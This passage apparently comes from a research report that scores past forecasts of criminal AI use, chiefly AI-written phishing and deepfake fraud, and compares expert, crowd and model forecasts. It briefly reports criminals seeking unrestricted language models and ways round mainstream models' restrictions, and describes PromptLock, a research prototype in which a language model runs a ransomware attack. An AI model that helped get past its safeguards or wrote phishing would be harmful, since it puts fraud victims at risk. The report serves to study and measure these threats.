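| The "yes" side of the 2018 bet: a deepfake scandal in the US midterms | Scandal in a US election | 2018 | Not in 2018 | At least +1 |
| UCL workshop, February 2019: impersonation is the most worrying AI crime | Routine use in fraud | None given | 2023 | Cannot be scored |
| Forrester, October 2019: heavy losses from deepfakes | Large-scale loss | 2020 | Probably by 2025 | Probably no more than +5 |
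| Forrester, October 2019: the same forecast, using its own figure | Business losses above $250 million | 2020 | Not recorded by the end of 2025 | At least +6 |
| Forcepoint, for 2020: ransomware gangs blackmail victims with deepfakes | Routine use | 2020 | Not recorded by the end of 2025 | At least +6 |
| Bateman, July 2020: payment fraud by live video call | First recorded use | None given | 2024 | Cannot be scored |
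| Deloitte, 2024: US fraud losses of $40 billion | Total reported losses | 2027 | Not yet known | Cannot be scored yet |

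## AI-written phishing: predicted and observed dates

AI-written phishing is even harder to identify than deepfake fraud, so forecasts about it are difficult to score. Researchers, IT managers and a British government agency made such forecasts between 2016 and 2024. Criminals now use AI to write deceptive messages, and they started roughly when the better forecasts implied they would. Nobody has shown how much extra money victims have lost as a result.

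### A phishing tool for Twitter

On 4 August 2016 John Seymour and Philip Tully, data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, presented a program called SNAP_R at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. It chose targets on Twitter and wrote each one a tweet with a link. *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* describes how Seymour and Tully trained a neural network on phishing messages from authorised security tests. They picked Twitter because its users reveal a lot about themselves and programs can post there easily. People on Twitter also write informally and often shorten their links, so an odd sentence or an unreadable address looks less suspicious than it would in an email from a bank.

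Reported success rates differ. *How to spear-phish Twitter users with greater success* (Bisson) gives 30% to 66%, while McGill University (2016) gives 40%, compared with 5–10% for ordinary phishing messages. That comparison probably overstates the program's advantage, since people may click on links in tweets more readily than on links in a stranger's email. Clicking a link also doesn't necessarily lead to a stolen password. Still, six years before ChatGPT came out, Seymour and Tully had good evidence that a machine could write personal phishing messages.

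*Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (Seymour and Tully, 2018) argued that attackers could benefit from data just as defenders do, but it didn't predict when criminals would start generating phishing posts. McGill wrote in August 2016 that there was no reason to think criminals had a system like Seymour and Tully's. A bank that took their demonstration as a sign of imminent attacks would have prepared about seven years too early.

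### The five-year outlook of 2018

In February 2018 Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 other researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, governments and others might misuse AI. They discussed the Twitter program and noted that the only publicly known attacks using AI were experiments by well-meaning researchers.

Brundage and his colleagues based their phishing forecast on the effort each message takes. A criminal could send one crude message to a million people, or spend hours studying one person and write something convincing. If AI did the studying and writing, the criminal could send convincing messages to a great many people. They expected this to bring more criminals into targeted phishing, and thought attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language. The forecast closely matches what Europol now reports about gangs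 outside the EU.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018) covered only technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, that is, by early 2023. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, just inside that period. The report did not say that criminals would be using such tools by then, so the five-year limit applies to when the technology would be feasible and only loosely to when criminals would adopt it.

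### BlackBerry's survey of IT managers

Two months after ChatGPT's release, the polling company OnePoll surveyed 1,500 IT decision-makers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia for BlackBerry, which sells security software. According to BlackBerry's *ChatGPT May Already Be Used in Nation State Cyberattacks* (2023), 51% predicted that a successful cyberattack would be credited to ChatGPT in less than a year. BlackBerry's *IT Leaders Predict ChatGPT Enabled Cyberattacks Are Imminent* (2023) reports that 78% expected this within two years.

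About half the respondents expected an attack by January 2024, so the median prediction was close to that date. Another 27% expected one during the following year, and the rest expected one later or never.

The survey is often a poor fit for debates about phishing because any type of attack would have fulfilled its prediction, even though the respondents' most common worry about ChatGPT, at 53%, was that it would help attackers write believable phishing emails. The word "credited" also makes the prediction easier to fulfill, since somebody only has to name ChatGPT as a cause.

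An attack met this description in time. In late December 2023, Chinese media reported that police had arrested four people over a ransomware attack on a company in Hangzhou the month before. The suspects had reportedly admitted using ChatGPT to improve their malware. The 51% were right, but the case did not involve phishing, and it was fairly safe to predict at least one attack somewhere in the world using a tool that already had millions of users. Treated as a probability, the group's 51% has a Brier score of (0.51 − 1)² = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for guessing 50%.

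### The British government's forecast to 2025

The most careful forecast came from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government agency that advises organisations on computer security. The NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, covers the following two years and draws partly on classified intelligence. It uses a standard British key for probabilities, in which "likely" means roughly 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. The NCSC made several claims that bear on phishing:

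- AI already allowed convincing messages without the mistakes that often give phishing away, and this would "highly likely" increase as more attackers used it.
- Less-skilled attackers would "almost certainly" become much more capable at simple operations such as targeted phishing.
- AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks.
- Criminals who used AI to get into networks would "likely" add to the threat from ransomware.
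- AI would make it difficult for everyone, including people who know a lot about security, to tell whether an email was genuine. The NCSC gave no probability for this one.

The NCSC also distinguished between attackers by skill, which few vendors do. It expected AI to make organised criminals somewhat better at phishing and similar deception, and to help novices more because they started with less skill. It thought more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025.

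The NCSC's test for whether its prediction was right is weak. It wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers had used AI effectively. But attacks can increase because more gangs enter the business or because victims pay more. AI could also save criminals a lot of work without increasing the number of attacks.

The NCSC later treated parts of the forecast as fulfilled. Late in 2024, its *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* described criminals as using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, in almost the same words as the prediction. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, from May 2025, states that attackers are "almost certainly already using AI" to deceive people and for several other tasks. This is slightly more cautious than the NCSC's January 2024 statement, which said without qualification that attackers were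 already using AI in phishing. As an intelligence agency, the NCSC may have excellent evidence for these claims, but outsiders can't check it, and the NCSC would again be judging its own forecast.

### Whether people fall for AI-written messages

In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 study participants and counted how many clicked the link (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*). A generic email got 12% to click. Emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient got 54%, and so did emails that an AI system had researched and written. When a person checked and corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

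The most useful comparison is with the experts, because it shows that the AI did the same job with far less labour, though it was no more persuasive. The gap between 12% and 54% mainly shows that personal messages work better than generic ones, whoever writes them. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2025 repeats both figures, and a hurried reader could easily mistake them there for click rates in real attacks. Both are rough estimates, because each group had about 25 people.

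*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues of 212 services that sold criminals access to language models without the usual restrictions. All 212 shared the same eight underlying systems. Lin's team used the services to produce phishing emails and websites, which they tested on paid online workers.

These trials make the NCSC's last claim plausible, since about half the recipients clicked. But the trials leave out the spam filters that stop many real messages, and none of the participants lost money. A gang also has to get the victim's password or payment after the click, then move the money somewhere safe.

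### What criminals write on open forums

The broadest study of how criminals use AI is by Hughes, Collier and Thomas, of the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from forums and chat channels about cybercrime. They searched for AI-related words in discussions that began after October 2022 and found 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

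They used software to group these threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI, and to track the topics month by month. No AI topic exceeded 100 threads in any month. The researchers also selected 3,203 threads for close reading: 300 at random, 300 from across the topics, and 2,603 that a language model had identified as relevant to AI coding. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

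About 80% of the threads the model selected were relevant, but it put nearly all of them in the wrong subcategory. Its selection was also full of long discussions about coding, because it had been instructed to look for them. In the random samples, by contrast, people mostly used AI for spam websites, social media bots and small frauds. A researcher who relied on the model alone would have greatly overestimated the interest in AI for hacking.

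Hughes and colleagues conclude that criminals have adopted AI mainly for work that was already repetitive and automated, such as running bots and producing "approach emails", the messages that open a fraud. They found no evidence that AI had transformed the technical side of cybercrime. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because ready-made scripts were easier to use. People who could already program saved some time.

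Forum members asked for free access to products advertised as AI for criminals and speculated about what they might do, but the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had used them successfully. People claiming to have developed one well-known product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Interest shifted to getting around the restrictions on mainstream models, but from late 2024 users complained that ways to do this were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week.

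There is less evidence on phishing than this conclusion suggests. The researchers write that their data offers "little direct insight" into AI in corporate and consumer fraud, which they think happens mostly in more professional groups. They learned more from romance scams and from people who pose as someone else in paid sexual chats. One user said others let an AI system answer messages by itself, but added that a complicated question would expose it. Users also complained that the public had become suspicious of automated messages, and some thought real human conversation was becoming more valuable. If these users are right, AI text could reduce what each message earns, even as criminals send more.

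Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575. Forum members had widely used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for coding since January. They mostly built ordinary business software, and many complained that they couldn't make money from it. The researchers still saw no major disruption to hacking, and wrote that using AI to quickly produce convincing phishing emails and other routine material was far more prominent.

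Studies of open forums miss private groups, which may make the most money. The researchers reply that useful tools would normally lead to a visible trade in guides and services. This argument is reasonable for tools that criminals need to buy from each other, but weaker for phishing text, because anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot for a polite email about an unpaid invoice.

### AI on the Dread forum

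Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, looked at where AI comes up in the course of a fraud. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a forum on the Tor anonymity network, from February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud, from learning technical skills to laundering the money, and searched for 32 AI-related expressions such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "WormGPT", a product sold to criminals.

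| Stage | What the communities discuss | AI mentions | Share of posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and skills | 682 | 1.04% |
| Acquisition | Stolen cards and data | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Attacks on banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

Only 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3% of the total, mentioned AI, and 62% of these were in the hacking community. According to the study's text, 86% of AI mentions were in the first three stages, but its counts give about 97%. Mentions per month rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, but none appeared in the community about banks until May 2024 or in the one about laundering until February 2025.

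A rough check suggests that the gap is real, even though those two communities are small. Outside the hacking community, about 0.14% of posts and comments mention AI. At that rate, the two communities together would have about 24 mentions, but they have eight. The dates of first mention are less reliable, since each depends on a single post or comment.

Sundriyal and colleagues take this as evidence that AI has not made every part of fraud easier. But their count of words cannot show whether phishing emails are AI-written. Criminals who write them would probably discuss them under hacking or fraud methods, where most of the AI mentions are. A criminal who asks a chatbot to correct an email also has no reason to tell a forum about it. The study is better evidence that AI hasn't yet changed how criminals launder money or get past banks' checks. Those steps may limit how much a gang can steal,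 however good its emails are.

### AI text in real email

In *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2025), Wei Hao and colleagues measured AI use directly by analysing malicious and unwanted emails that the security company Barracuda had caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They trained software to recognise text from language models. They measured its false-alarm rate by running it on emails from before ChatGPT's release, nearly all of which people must have written.

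The share of AI-written messages rose after ChatGPT came out. By April 2025 it was about 51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise. Much of the spam was advertising, so 14% is the more relevant figure for fraud. Business email compromise messages are often short and aimed at one person, so detection software has less text to judge and criminals have less need for AI's help.

Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* described a similar trend. One of the company's partners had found that the share of malicious emails with AI-generated text doubled over two years. That share may have started very low, and the estimate again depends on detection software, which may miss AI-generated text that a criminal has edited and may flag an email that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied up.

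These measurements are the best independent evidence that criminals routinely use AI to write messages. Together with the NCSC's statement of January 2024, they suggest that routine use began in 2023 or 2024. Researchers will probably never identify the first case, because the earliest AI-written phishing emails looked like any others.

### Complaints fell while losses rose

If AI made phishing much more effective, victims should be losing more money than they otherwise would. The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, has three years of comparable figures for phishing:

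| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint | Complaints from people aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 298,878 | $18.7 million | $63 | 2,856 |
| 2024 | 193,407 | $70.0 million | $362 | 23,252 |
| 2025 | 191,561 | $215.8 million | $1,127 | 48,064 |

Complaints fell by 36% in two years, while losses rose more than elevenfold. These figures are not enough to show whether predictions about AI-written phishing were right, though a sceptic could cite the fall in complaints and a security vendor the rise in losses.

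Most people who report phishing have probably lost nothing and want to pass on a suspicious message. Complaints can fall because filters catch more of these messages, because people get tired of reporting them, or because the messages have become so convincing that fewer people recognise them. The drop is therefore compatible with AI having no effect and with AI being very effective.

The rise in losses has several possible causes besides AI. IC3's phishing category includes text messages and phone calls, but a theft that began with a phished password may be listed under business email compromise instead. Small differences in classification could have a big effect, because business email compromise is so much larger that moving about 6% of its losses into phishing would produce the whole increase. There is no sign that the FBI did this. The rise also looks larger because it is measured from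 2023, an unusually low year. The FBI's report on 2022 gave phishing losses of $52.1 million, so the increase since then is about fourfold.

The ages of people complaining also changed abruptly. People aged 60 or over filed 1% of phishing complaints in 2023 and 25% in 2025. Their average loss rose only from about $1,170 to $1,600, while everyone else's rose from $52 to $967. Complaints from the older group rose seventeenfold within two years, which suggests a change in how people report phishing or how IC3 records it, although criminals may well have turned to older victims too.

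In 2025, 803 phishing complaints (0.4%) mentioned AI, with losses of $10.3 million (5% of all phishing losses). The average loss was about $12,800, roughly 12 times that of other phishing complaints. AI may have helped criminals steal larger sums, or people who lost a lot may have looked more closely at what happened and written longer complaints, which would be more likely to mention AI. There are no earlier figures to show whether these losses were rising.

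Losses involving AI-written messages very probably passed the $50 million threshold for large-scale loss in 2025, if investment scams are counted along with phishing and business email compromise. AI-related phishing and business email compromise together came to $40.5 million that year, and some of that involved cloned voices. But the FBI also writes that investment scammers use AI to generate thousands of different conversations with victims. If AI-written messages played a part in about 1.5% of the $632 million in AI-related investment losses, the total would pass $50 million.

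Even then, the criminals might have stolen much of the money without AI. To measure how much AI contributed, researchers could compare what the same gang earned from similar victims with and without it, but no one has published a comparison of this kind.

### The scores

The forecasts about use did well. The NCSC gave an 80–90% probability that criminals would use AI more in deceptive messages, and Hao's measurements support that forecast. At the midpoint of that range, the Brier score is (0.85 − 1)² = 0.02, which is very good, though the trend was already under way when the NCSC made the forecast. The NCSC was even more confident that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks, but that claim cannot be scored because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI.

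| Forecast | Milestone | Predicted date | Observed date | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seymour and Tully, August 2016: software can write targeted phishing | Routine use | None given | 2023 or 2024 | Cannot be scored |
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, February 2018: AI makes targeted phishing cheap | Routine use | 2023, if its five-year outlook counts as a deadline | 2023 or 2024 | 0 to +1 |
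| BlackBerry survey, January 2023: a successful attack credited to ChatGPT (51% of respondents) | First recorded use in any type of attack | By January 2024 | November 2023 | 0 |
| NCSC, January 2024: more use of AI in deceptive messages | Growth in use | By January 2026 | By April 2025 | 0 |
| NCSC, January 2024: less-skilled attackers become much better at targeted phishing | Measured gain in ability | By the end of 2025 | Not measured | Cannot be scored |
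| NCSC, January 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Increase caused by AI | By January 2026 | Not known | Cannot be scored |

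## Experts compared with tournaments and panels

To judge the experts' skill, we need to know how well other people, or a simple rule, would have done on the same questions. The British government's forecast about AI-written phishing had a Brier score of 0.02, where 0 is perfect. If anyone who followed the news would have given the same forecast, a bank can't use that score to judge the agency's skill.

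### The White Hat tournament

The White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament, which ended on 1 June 2023, ran on Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events and are scored for accuracy. *Findings from the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) describes 43 questions on subjects from ransomware to government policy. The organisers hoped that a crowd's forecasts could make up for the shortage of consistent public data on security.

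Six questions ended without a clear answer. Of the other 37, 31 were yes-or-no questions, and 30 of those resolved "no". For example, there was no publicly known breach of a popular online identity service in 2022 or successful cyberattack on that year's men's World Cup. The only question that resolved "yes" was whether the US government would accuse Russia of trying to influence the 2022 midterm elections with disinformation. The crowd gave the correct answer a probability above 50% on 28 of the 31 questions.

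Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, where higher is better. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50% scores 0, a perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast on the wrong side of 50% scores below 0. Numerical questions use a different scale, so their scores are comparable only with each other.

| Forecast | White Hat, yes-or-no | All Metaculus, yes-or-no | White Hat, numerical | All Metaculus, numerical |
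|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the crowd | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| Forecast that gives more weight to people with good records | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.44 |

The crowd did better than usual on yes-or-no questions and about half as well as usual on numerical ones. There were only five numerical questions, so the poor result could be bad luck, but numbers about crime are also hard to predict. In Metaculus' *What percent of ransomware victims whose data was encrypted will report paying*, 49 people forecast the share for 2022, which turned out to be 46%. Their median forecast was 27.6%, and they thought there was about a 50% chance that the share would be between 21.5% and 33.2%.

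Some White Hat questions could not be answered because companies stopped publishing the necessary figures. The organisers had expected Microsoft to report the average price of a ransomware kit again, and the security company Proofpoint to report how many organisations had suffered at least ten successful phishing attacks. Anyone checking a forecast about crime faces the same problem, since vendors can stop publishing a statistic at any time.

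### Saying 5% every time

Brooks and colleagues point out that the yes-or-no scores are impressive only if the questions were hard. One way to find out is to imagine a forecaster who knew nothing about security and answered 5% to all 31 questions. That person would have been off by 0.05 on the 30 events that didn't happen and by 0.95 on the one that did:

Brier score = (30 × 0.05² + 1 × 0.95²) / 31 = 0.9775 / 31 ≈ 0.03

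This forecaster's score of 0.03 would look excellent for a security expert, but it comes entirely from the base rate, because dramatic events rarely happen within a given year. The forecaster gave the one event that happened exactly the same chance as the 30 that didn't, so the score doesn't reflect any ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

It is easy to choose 5% after seeing the results, but other low numbers would also have worked:

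| Answer to all 31 questions | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |

The crowd's median scored 0.43, worse than saying 20% every time. The forecast that favoured people with good records scored 0.64, about the same as saying 20%. These comparisons are slightly rough, because Metaculus also counted a 32nd question, a numerical one whose answer fell outside the permitted range. Even if a forecaster who said 5% every time had got that question badly wrong too, their logarithmic score would have been 0.66.

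The rule of saying 5% every time would have done worse in a more eventful year, with a Brier score of 0.15 if five of the 31 events had happened. It would also do very badly on questions about trends already under way, such as whether criminals will use more AI next year. A forecaster has to find the base rate for the kind of event in question, and "no" is a good first guess mainly for sudden, spectacular events.

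The organisers expected experienced security practitioners to judge such events better than the general public, but the tournament couldn't test this because it had no separate group of experts. Brooks and colleagues recommend recruiting one next time. About 35% of the early participants were new to Metaculus, but nobody knows how many of them worked in security. There was some sign that people with more experience on Metaculus did better than newcomers.

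### Security professionals and their colleagues

Vendors' yearly lists rest on the idea that security experts can predict developments better than other people. Chenette tested part of this idea in a University of California master's thesis, *An Analysis Of Judgment Variability Amongst Cybersecurity Participants*. Chenette used 20 surveys with different kinds of security forecasting questions to compare the answers of security professionals with those of other IT workers. The results did not support the claim that the security professionals' judgments were distinct.

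This finding doesn't show whether either group was accurate, because similar forecasts can be equally good or equally bad. There may also be a difference between the groups that the thesis didn't detect. But if they really do give much the same forecasts, a company would learn little from a security consultant's prediction that it couldn't learn by asking its own IT department. The thesis doesn't support ignoring specialists altogether, because IT workers know far more about computers than most people.

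Ryan McGeehan, who writes online as "magoo", has organised panels of security professionals and published their forecasts with the outcomes in *Previous Forecasts*. The panels gave probabilities, and he lists their bad scores along with the good ones, which makes this record much more useful than most vendors' reviews.

In September 2018, one panel of 15 security professionals and a research scientist estimated the chance that, during that month, somebody would discover attackers using a critical flaw in Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser. McGeehan gave them an interview with a former Google employee and data on earlier bugs. After a discussion, about half of them changed their forecasts, some by as much as ten percentage points. The panel settled on 1.64%, or roughly one such month every five years, and nobody reported an attack.

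The panels did well on all four questions about browsers, with scores between almost 0 and 0.07. They did much worse on flaws that were in the news. One panel's listed score of 0.86 implies that it saw about a 66% chance that someone would find a worm, a program that spreads by itself, using the Log4Shell flaw within 90 days. That didn't happen. Another panel apparently expected attacks on the Windows flaw BlueKeep before August 2019, but none had appeared by then. The specialists had good reason to think both flaws were dangerous, but they overestimated how quickly criminals would move.

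The panels also sometimes underestimated threats. One panel forecast whether an attack on a decentralised finance network, which handles cryptocurrency without a bank, would cause losses above $100 million before June 2022. Such an attack happened, and the panel's score of 0.65 was worse than a guess of 50% would have earned.

The 12 scores in McGeehan's table average 0.289. This average is not comparable to the 0.25 that a forecaster gets for always saying 50%, because some of the scores add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles them. For example, a forecast of a 94.42% chance of no critical attack on the Firefox browser is listed as scoring 0.006, but the usual formula gives 0.003. At least one score also seems to be wrong. A panel gave a 47% chance to a large privacy fine against a Fortune 500 company, and the judge decided that no fine had been large enough. On the doubled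 scale that should score 0.44, but the table has 0.56, the score for the opposite outcome.

### A model tested on past years

Companies can also forecast incidents with a statistical model. Cyentia, which analyses security data, uses one to estimate how likely an organisation is to have a security incident in the next year. Cyentia's *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* describes a test of this model on earlier years. The analysts gave the model only the data up to June 2021 and compared its forecast for the following year with what happened. They repeated this with data up to June 2022 and June 2023.

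All three results fell within the model's confidence interval, the range predicted to contain the true figure. Its forecast was most accurate for the year from June 2021. For the next year it predicted an increase, but not how steep it would be. By June 2023 the forecasts had caught up with the increase, though they may then have missed the start of a levelling-off.

This is a respectable result, but a backtest is easier than a real forecast because the analysts already knew what had happened and could have chosen a design that suited those years. A wide enough confidence interval will also contain almost any result. The model's weakness at turning points matters most for new crimes. A model of this kind needs data on past incidents, so it could not have predicted when SIM swapping would start.

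### Specialists against general forecasters

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how well security specialists and skilled general forecasters predict when criminals will adopt a technology. An unpublished one may exist. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in the online discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that the institute had completed private research on AI and cybersecurity risk and would publish some of it soon.

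The closest scored comparison on AI misuse concerns biology. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025. The trial measured uplift, meaning how much a tool raises what a person can do. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

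| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. All the groups expected AI to help, while the trial found no significant effect. The models tested are now well over a year old, so the trial is better evidence about the forecasters than about what AI can do today.

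Experts predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 members of the two groups on threats such as nuclear war and AI. On four tests of AI ability, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that took place, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

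Forecasters also underestimated AI's skill at hacking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. They expected the best score on Cybench, a set of professional hacking exercises, to reach 62% by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%. A forecaster can therefore underestimate what AI can do and, as in the biology trial, overestimate how much it will help people do harm, and an expert who corrects for one of these errors may make the other worse.

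There is still a case for asking specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 AI risk experts, chosen because the researchers thought general forecasters lacked the knowledge to tell 24 kinds of risk apart. It also acknowledges that specialists may be less well calibrated, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found that the judgments of about 2,000 national security officials were "overwhelmingly overconfident".

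Researchers have asked security experts about criminals' use of AI, but without another group to compare them with or outcomes to check their answers against. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts estimated how likely a cybercrime group would be to build and use malware successfully with help from increasingly capable AI models. The researchers invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. They excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood a question. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part.

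These panels are small partly because they are slow and expensive to run. Many use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. According to *Scalable Delphi* (2026), three rounds typically take three to four months, and an expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

Two recent sets of forecasts are more closely related to cybercrime. In one, which began in December 2025, 67 people made forecasts for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), which asked about vital services, such as power or hospitals, in any G20 country before July 2026. Its background notes cited a survey in which half the respondents at such organisations said they had already faced an AI-powered attack. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and the event didn't happen.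 This was a single question about governments rather than criminals, but the crowd was right not to treat the survey's 50% as the chance of a serious disruption.

In May and June 2026, AI experts forecast the total losses that Americans will report to the FBI. These experts are not security specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median forecasts for 2026 as $25 billion if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. If losses grow by 26% again, as they did in 2025, they will reach about $26 billion. The FBI's figure for 2026 will be the first chance to check these forecasts. For 2031, the experts expect $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

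### Getting a more useful forecast

A bank that hears a warning can ask the forecaster for a probability and a date. "AI will transform ransomware in 2027" could become "What is the chance that Chainalysis's first count of ransom payments for 2027 will exceed $1 billion?" Naming a second source is wise in case Chainalysis stops publishing the figure. People often find very small probabilities difficult, so McGeehan suggested thinking of them as frequencies. A 1% chance in any given month means the event would happen in about one month every eight years.

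The bank should look up the base rate before it hears the expert's number, because a vivid story can make a rare event seem likely. The base rate should come from more than one or two observations. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many global victims of data-leaking ransomware will there be* (2025) cites 965 victims in March 2025 and 528 in April. Using March alone as the base rate would have overestimated April by more than 80%. For a yearly total, extending the trend gives a similar starting point, as it did with Deloitte's fraud forecast. The expert can then explain why this case should be different.

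Asking several people separately and averaging their answers also helps. In the 2022 tournament, the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Suppose three advisers put the chance of a crime happening this year at 10%, 20% and 60%, for an average of 30%. If it doesn't happen, the average forecast has a Brier score of 0.09, while the advisers' own scores average 0.14. If it does happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.54. The average forecast can't score worse than the advisers' average score, though it can score worse than the best adviser. The gain is smaller when the advisers aren't independent, as with vendors who read each other's lists.

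Averages are less reliable for sums of money. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that experts' numerical forecasts sometimes miss by so much that adding more experts may not stabilize the average. If four people expect losses of $20 million, $30 million, $40 million and $50 million and a fifth expects $5 billion, the average is just over $1 billion. The median, $40 million, is closer to what most of them believe, but the bank should still ask the fifth person why their figure is so high.

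## Why predictions of criminal use miss on timing

Averaging several people's forecasts doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Forecasters who misjudged the four crimes tended to go wrong in similar ways, and a reader can look for the same faults in a new warning by asking five questions:

1. Does the warning infer criminal use from a demonstration?
2. Does the new method pay better than the old one?
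3. What does the forecaster gain from the warning?
4. Could the warning have changed the outcome by prompting people to defend themselves?
5. Does the wording allow the forecast to fail?

The evidence behind these questions consists mostly of arguments and individual cases, with only a few measurements.

### From demonstration to crime

On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) said it had discovered "the first AI-powered ransomware". The program, PromptLock, used a language model to write its attack scripts as it ran and to decide whether to copy or encrypt a victim's files. ESET called it a proof of concept but added that the threat was "very real".

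PromptLock turned out to be a university project. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, doctoral student Md Raz and his colleagues had built it to show that a language model could carry out a whole attack. A week after the announcement, ESET posted an update citing the university's prototype as support for its view that PromptLock wasn't working malware in criminal use, but still called it the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* pointed out that criminals were already using AI in other extortion attacks, so the general warning was sound even though PromptLock was not evidence for it.

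This is a single case, but Hughes and colleagues, who studied criminals' forums, argue more generally that experienced researchers in a well-funded laboratory can do things most criminals can't, and that an attack that works may still do little for a gang's business. Their example is Rowhammer, an attack that criminals have largely ignored. It corrupts data in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading nearby parts of that memory.

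Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, compare cybercriminals to entrepreneurs and set out six stages that help to explain why some crimes grow and others don't. Ransomware fits the stages well:

| Stage | What it covers | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What must exist before the crime can start | Public-key encryption, and companies that can't work without their files |
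| Barriers to entry | Skills or resources that newcomers lack | Writing reliable malware took skill, until developers began supplying it to affiliates |
| Paths to scale | Ways to grow beyond the first experiments | Many affiliates attack at once for a share of the ransoms |
| Bottlenecks | Steps that hold back growth | Prepaid vouchers suited only small ransoms, while Bitcoin allowed large ones |
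| Weak defences | Defenders who are absent or ineffective | Many companies had poor backups, and backups can't stop a gang from publishing stolen files |
| Saturation | Limits such as competition for victims | In 2025 gangs claimed 50% more victims, but total payments hardly changed |

A demonstration usually tests only one or two of these stages. Young and Yung's 1996 prototype showed that the encryption worked, but not how a criminal could collect large ransoms. PromptLock showed that a language model could run an attack, but provided no evidence that a gang would earn more this way than with ordinary ransomware.

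The six stages come from case studies of known crimes, and Anderson and colleagues claim only that their approach "may help predict" new crimes. The model doesn't include how long each stage lasts, so analysts can use it to identify forecasts that may be too early, but not to estimate by how many years.

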